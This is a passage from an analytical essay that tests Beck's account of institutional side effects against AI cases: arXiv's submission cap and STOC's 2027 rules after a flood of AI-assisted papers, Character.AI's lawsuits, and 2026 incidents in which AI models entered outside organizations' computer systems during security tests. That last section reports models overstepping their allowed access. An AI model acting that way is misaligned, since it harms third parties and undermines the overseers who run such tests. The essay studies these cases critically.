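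Brune and van Erven (2026), in *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI*, a draft plan for Dutch mathematics, describe this in terms borrowed from the mathematician Terence Tao. Correct proofs of hard results used to be scarce. Journals, careers, prizes and doctoral programmes developed to reward them, on the assumption that anyone who could prove a hard theorem had gained some insight in doing so. Now proofs are abundant, and producing one no longer implies that someone has gained insight.

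This case is much closer to Beck's account than to the example of the ten developers. An institution relied on proofs being slow and difficult to find, a condition that nobody had set up and hardly anybody had noticed. A successful technology removed that condition. arXiv relied on a similar one. Boboris writes that there used to be a practical limit on how fast anyone could produce independent papers, so moderators only had to restrain the few submitters who far exceeded it. The slowness of writing therefore limited the demands on the volunteers' time.

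The flood of papers is mostly an incentive problem, and the doubt about merit is mostly a second-order side effect. Each could exist without the other. If every researcher had a secure job and no reason to pad a list of publications, the flood would shrink, but a committee reading a brilliant proof still couldn't tell whether its author understood it. If all authors fully understood their AI-assisted papers, the committee could easily judge them as scientists, but it would still have 1,665 papers to read. In practice the two problems make each other worse, because a committee with too many papers to read is more likely to count them instead of reading them.

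The doubt also extends to other evidence that committees might use. Fortnow expects authors to word statements about their AI use carefully, or misleadingly, once jobs depend on these statements, and many letters of recommendation now seem to come from AI as well. Beck and Lau could not demonstrate such links between institutions. In this case the links are at least easy to describe, although Fortnow offers them as a practitioner's observations and doesn't measure them.

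### Rules, experiments and proposals

Beck's fourth link, from the harm to the institutions, requires an identifiable change in those institutions. Such changes are easy to overcount. In the autumn of 2026, theorists produced new rules, proposals, surveys and many blog posts, all of which can look like a profession transforming itself.

| Step | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| arXiv's cap of two submissions a month | In force since 1 October; arXiv calls it a "stopgap" |
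| STOC's rules for 2027 | In force for one edition; the organizers call them experiments |
| At most three recent works per job candidate | A proposal by a group of theory faculty |
| Changes to FOCS, the other leading theory conference | A survey, open until 4 January 2027 and not binding |

Only the first two are changes in what an institution does. Before arXiv introduced its cap, according to Gault, each moderator could already limit submission rates at their own discretion. Within the previous year, arXiv had also stopped taking most review articles and position papers in computer science, begun requiring newcomers to get an endorsement from an established author, and announced one-year bans for people who submit AI slop. A sociologist would do better to study this sequence than the cap alone.

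STOC went further with binding rules in its call for papers, which limit each author to five submissions, end anonymous submission and require every listed author to be human. Authors may use AI freely but must disclose any substantial use. They must also submit a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which one of them explains the work. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* let reviewers reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits, and treat a paper without a video as withdrawn. Some of the 1,665 papers may have dropped out on 16 November for lack of a video.

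The video works rather like the charge on fast developers. An author who understands the proof can record it in an afternoon, while one who doesn't has to learn the subject first or risk rejection. The video therefore discourages exactly the papers that the committee doesn't want. A limit of five submissions can't do this, and probably few theorists wanted to submit more than five papers to one conference.

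These rules also look like what Beck and Lau found in Munich, where some institutions tried to restore old boundaries by force of will and others made room for ambiguity. STOC does both, since it requires a human author to appear on camera but lets authors, committee members and reviewers use language models. arXiv's cap is closer to pure restoration. The biologist Avasthi (2026) objects that AI removed a limit on research output and that arXiv is reimposing one by policy, based on how much free time its volunteers have. On this view, a scientist who gets from question to result in days has to wait so that an old system can stay as it is.

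The objection has some merit, but it would be stronger if arXiv had called the cap a solution. And Avasthi agrees that volunteer moderators can't easily handle so many papers.

Other theorists doubt that new rules are the change that matters. In *Speeding Up the Process of Mourning*, Reingold (2026) describes the hope that work can stay more or less the same if venues adjust their rules a little as bargaining, the stage of grief. Canonne (2026), in *TCS, AI, and the Adults in the Room*, asks senior colleagues to work out why society pays for theoretical computer science at all. Both want what Beck calls reflection. So far, venues have changed their rules more because committees are overloaded than because anyone has answered Canonne's question.

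### Would hiring by three papers stop the flood?

The hiring proposal targets the incentive to publish many thin papers. As Fortnow quotes it, committees should consider at most three works from July 2026 onward, chosen by the candidate, and any number of earlier ones. They should also test more thoroughly whether candidates understand these works, for instance through a blackboard talk. In the calculation above, 22 of the 25 thin papers would then not help their author get hired.

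One department can't achieve this alone. If a candidate applies to twenty departments, and one reads three of the candidate's papers while the other nineteen count publications, the candidate will still write for the nineteen. Harlev (2026), in *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees*, asks institutions to announce what they will reward in the current hiring season without waiting for others. Fortnow points out that departments can't easily pause hiring until things are clearer, because they may lose the position.

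Many European institutions already ask applicants for about three papers, as Huiberts notes in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta*. National research funders in Germany and the Netherlands judge applicants on a small selection of their work, and the British evaluation of universities uses a similar principle. Huiberts has sat on several hiring committees, and all of them used the three-paper format. AI may explain why American theorists took up the idea in 2026, but the idea did not begin as a response to AI flooding the journals.

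The European practice also allows a test. If rewards for quantity drive the flood of papers, researchers whose careers depend on three papers should have increased their output less since 2024 than researchers in the same field whose committees count papers. The comparison would be rough, because European researchers also look for work in America and the three-paper format is far from universal even though it is common, according to Huiberts, who met it in only one or two of the jobs she applied for. But if the two groups' output grew equally fast, the incentive explanation would be doubtful, and easier writing alone might explain the flood.

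### Did the cap fail?

The October record is weaker evidence than it seems that arXiv capped submissions, that submissions rose, and that the cap therefore doesn't work.

Adjusted for October's extra day, submissions rose by about 1% from September, from 1,345 to 1,360 a day. They had grown by almost 3% a month on average over the previous two years. Concluding from these figures that the cap slowed growth would be just as hasty, since submissions vary with the academic calendar and a single month proves little either way.

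The cap also doesn't limit the total number of papers. At two papers each, about 21,000 submitters are enough to produce 42,152 papers. The blogger telescoper (2026) noticed the day after the announcement that the limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, not to all its authors, so members of a large collaboration can take turns. arXiv wanted to stop a few people from using up the moderators' time. Its success would show in waiting times, support tickets and rejections, which are hard to infer from the monthly total.

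STOC may have added to the October figure. Its call for papers told authors to post their work on arXiv before the deadline of 2 November, and 1,665 papers is close to the increase of 1,789 between September and October. The match is probably a coincidence, because many authors would have posted their papers anyway and some must have done so earlier. Still, it shows how one institution's remedy can add to another's workload.

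arXiv's cap may have forced STOC to change its rule, but the same documents don't establish this. The call for papers made posting on arXiv compulsory. In the explanation of the policies, however, the organizers say that they will publish the submissions themselves, and the public list does link to copies of the papers. An author with five papers could hardly have posted them all on arXiv in one month under the cap. If the cap did force the change, it would be a small, clean example of the coupling between institutions that Beck and Lau were looking for. But the explanation doesn't mention the cap, and it gives other reasons for publishing the papers, such as letting reviewers use AI without breaching confidentiality. Before anyone uses the example, they should find out which document came first and ask an organizer why the wording differs.

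The publishing case reaches the second grade, the same mechanism. Authors keep causing a harm that everybody can see because stopping alone would hurt them and help their rivals, as it would have for a maker of CFCs in 1980. The case doesn't yet reach the third grade, the same whole chain. Two institutions have provisionally changed their rules, but changes to how departments hire and promote, which matters most for careers, have so far only been proposed. If many departments adopted the proposal and gave the flood as the reason in their minutes or announcements, the chain would be nearly complete. If submission records showed that a few hundred people were responsible for most of the growth, the case would drop to the first grade, because arXiv could then deal with the harm person by person.

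### Companion chatbots

Character.AI let people talk with invented characters, and many of its users were teenagers. In October 2024 a mother in Florida sued the company after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking with its chatbots. She alleged that the company had designed the chatbots to keep users emotionally attached and done too little to protect children. Other families also sued. In 2026 the company went bankrupt and put its platform up for sale.

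An account of structural risk would start with business incentives. A company whose users leave when they get bored earns more from a chatbot that is hard to stop using, and a lonely teenager may find it hardest to stop. No employee has to intend harm. A rival that designs for longer conversations can take users away, so the company faces pressure similar to that on the ten developers.

The single-actor test counts against this reading, at least for the harm alleged in the suits. The company could have kept minors off the service or restricted what they could do there. It ended open-ended chats for users under 18 in November 2025, without any agreement among its competitors. That was thirteen months after the first suit, although it had added some safeguards in between. If the families' account is accurate, the early harm looks like negligence on the ladder borrowed from law. The company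 was told of the danger in detail in October 2024, so any later harm of the same kind moves up to recklessness.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's wording, which concerns the level of risk, again gives a different answer from the literal test. If the teenagers who left Character.AI moved to another chatbot with the same design, each company could truthfully say that its own restraint would have protected nobody. Each would still be responsible for its own product, just as a shop that sells alcohol to children is responsible even if the shop next door would also sell it to them.

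The bankruptcy followed lawsuits over harm to children, and a reader of Beck could conclude too quickly that the harm brought down an institution. Companies also fail because they run out of money, lose users or pay too much for computing, and the move against open-ended chats for minors may itself have driven customers away. The court file would help show how much the lawsuits mattered, since a bankrupt company has to list what it owes and to whom. If damages and legal costs make up a small part of the debts, the suits were at most one cause among several.

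Even if the suits caused the failure, the end of one company is a modest second-order effect. The ministry that fell after BSE had set the rules for a whole industry, whereas Character.AI was one firm in a market. A buyer of its platform takes over the same product, many of the same users and the same incentive to keep them talking. A comparable institutional change would be a duty of care that courts or legislatures apply to all such products.

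This case gets the first grade, "the same outline". Internal documents could raise it to the second grade if they showed that managers rejected a safer design because they expected to lose users to a competitor. Figures on where teenagers went after November 2025 could also raise it. Evidence that comparable companies had protected minors from the start and kept their customers would confirm that this was ordinary negligence.

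### Models that entered outside systems

In 2026 several AI companies disclosed that their models had entered other organizations' computer systems during security tests meant to find out how dangerous the models were. The companies did not intend the break-ins, and the harm came from an activity meant to reduce harm, which is the kind of irony Beck wrote about.

The irony doesn't explain how the incidents happened, though. A model with no connection to the outside world can't enter anyone's systems, so one company acting alone could have prevented its own incident by sealing off its test environment. By the single-actor test, each incident taken alone is an accident. Shah and colleagues would call it misalignment or a mistake depending on what the model knew.

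Several companies had such incidents, which is a reason to look for a common cause but doesn't show what it was. They may all have rushed their testing to release a model before their competitors. They may have copied one another's methods or used the same contractors. Or they may all have underestimated what the newest models would do, in which case the problem was ignorance and a published warning would do much to prevent more incidents. Only the first explanation would make the incidents structural in the sense that a race between companies caused them. The evidence for it would be a case in which somebody wanted to isolate a test properly and a manager decided that there wasn't time.

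In September 2026 the White House concluded an accord with leading AI companies, and it later set a deadline for them to engage outside auditors. If this case followed Beck's account of BSE, the break-ins would be the first-order side effect and the auditors the second-order one. The order of events is consistent with that reading but isn't evidence for it. The accord also came weeks before a midterm election, after years of argument about how to regulate AI, and companies may prefer an accord to a law. Any of these could have produced the accord even if there had been no break-ins.

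To establish the link, a historian would check whether the text of the accord refers to the incidents, whether officials raised them in the negotiations, and whether any company changed its position after a disclosure. If a draft from before the first disclosure already included the auditors, the incidents can't have put them there, though they may have helped to keep them in.

The deadline raises a separate problem because an agreement to hire an auditor only announces a change, whereas the agriculture ministry actually closed. The accord would count as a comparable change only if auditors were at work with the access they need, and if a company at some point did something it didn't want to do because an auditor had objected. Auditors who report to the company, and whose reports have no consequences, could have as little effect as a charge too small to slow any of the ten developers.

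So this case also gets the first grade, but only for the incidents, because no causal link between them and the accord has been established. Proof that competition had shortened the tests would raise the incidents to the second grade. The third grade would require that proof, documents connecting the incidents to the accord, and auditors with some power over what companies release.

### Choosing cases that fit

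The publishing case did best, but this may be because the evidence for it is easier to find. Theorists write a lot, mostly in public, and are used to stating their assumptions. Their conferences publish the number of submissions and the reasons for new rules. A chatbot company keeps its engagement data to itself, and a security team has good reasons not to publish everything. The mechanism may therefore be equally common in these fields but harder to see.

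Starting from institutions that responded also introduces a bias. A search for AI side effects that changed an institution will find arXiv and STOC, which can make such changes seem more common than they are. A fairer test would choose conferences by how fast their submissions grew and then look up how they responded. STOC's explanation includes some of the growth figures. SODA, another theory conference, received 50% more papers for 2027 than for 2026, and ITCS received 66% more. Submissions to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, rose from 12,000 to 20,000 and then to 60,000 in two years.

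If Beck's account is right about this field, the conferences under most strain should have changed their rules most, or at least first. ICLR should therefore have changed its rules much more than STOC. If ICLR has only recruited more reviewers, then the size of the harm is a poor guide to institutional change, and something else (a small community whose members know one another, or a committee of 99 people willing to argue) explains why STOC acted. FOCS will also be a useful comparison, because it draws on nearly the same authors. *FOCS community survey* (Rabani, Canetti and Servedio) asks which of the conference's traditional goals should remain a priority, with choices including selecting the best work and introducing young researchers to the field. If FOCS keeps its old rules for 2027 and handles its submissions without much trouble, that will count against the claim that the flood of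 submissions forced STOC to change its rules.
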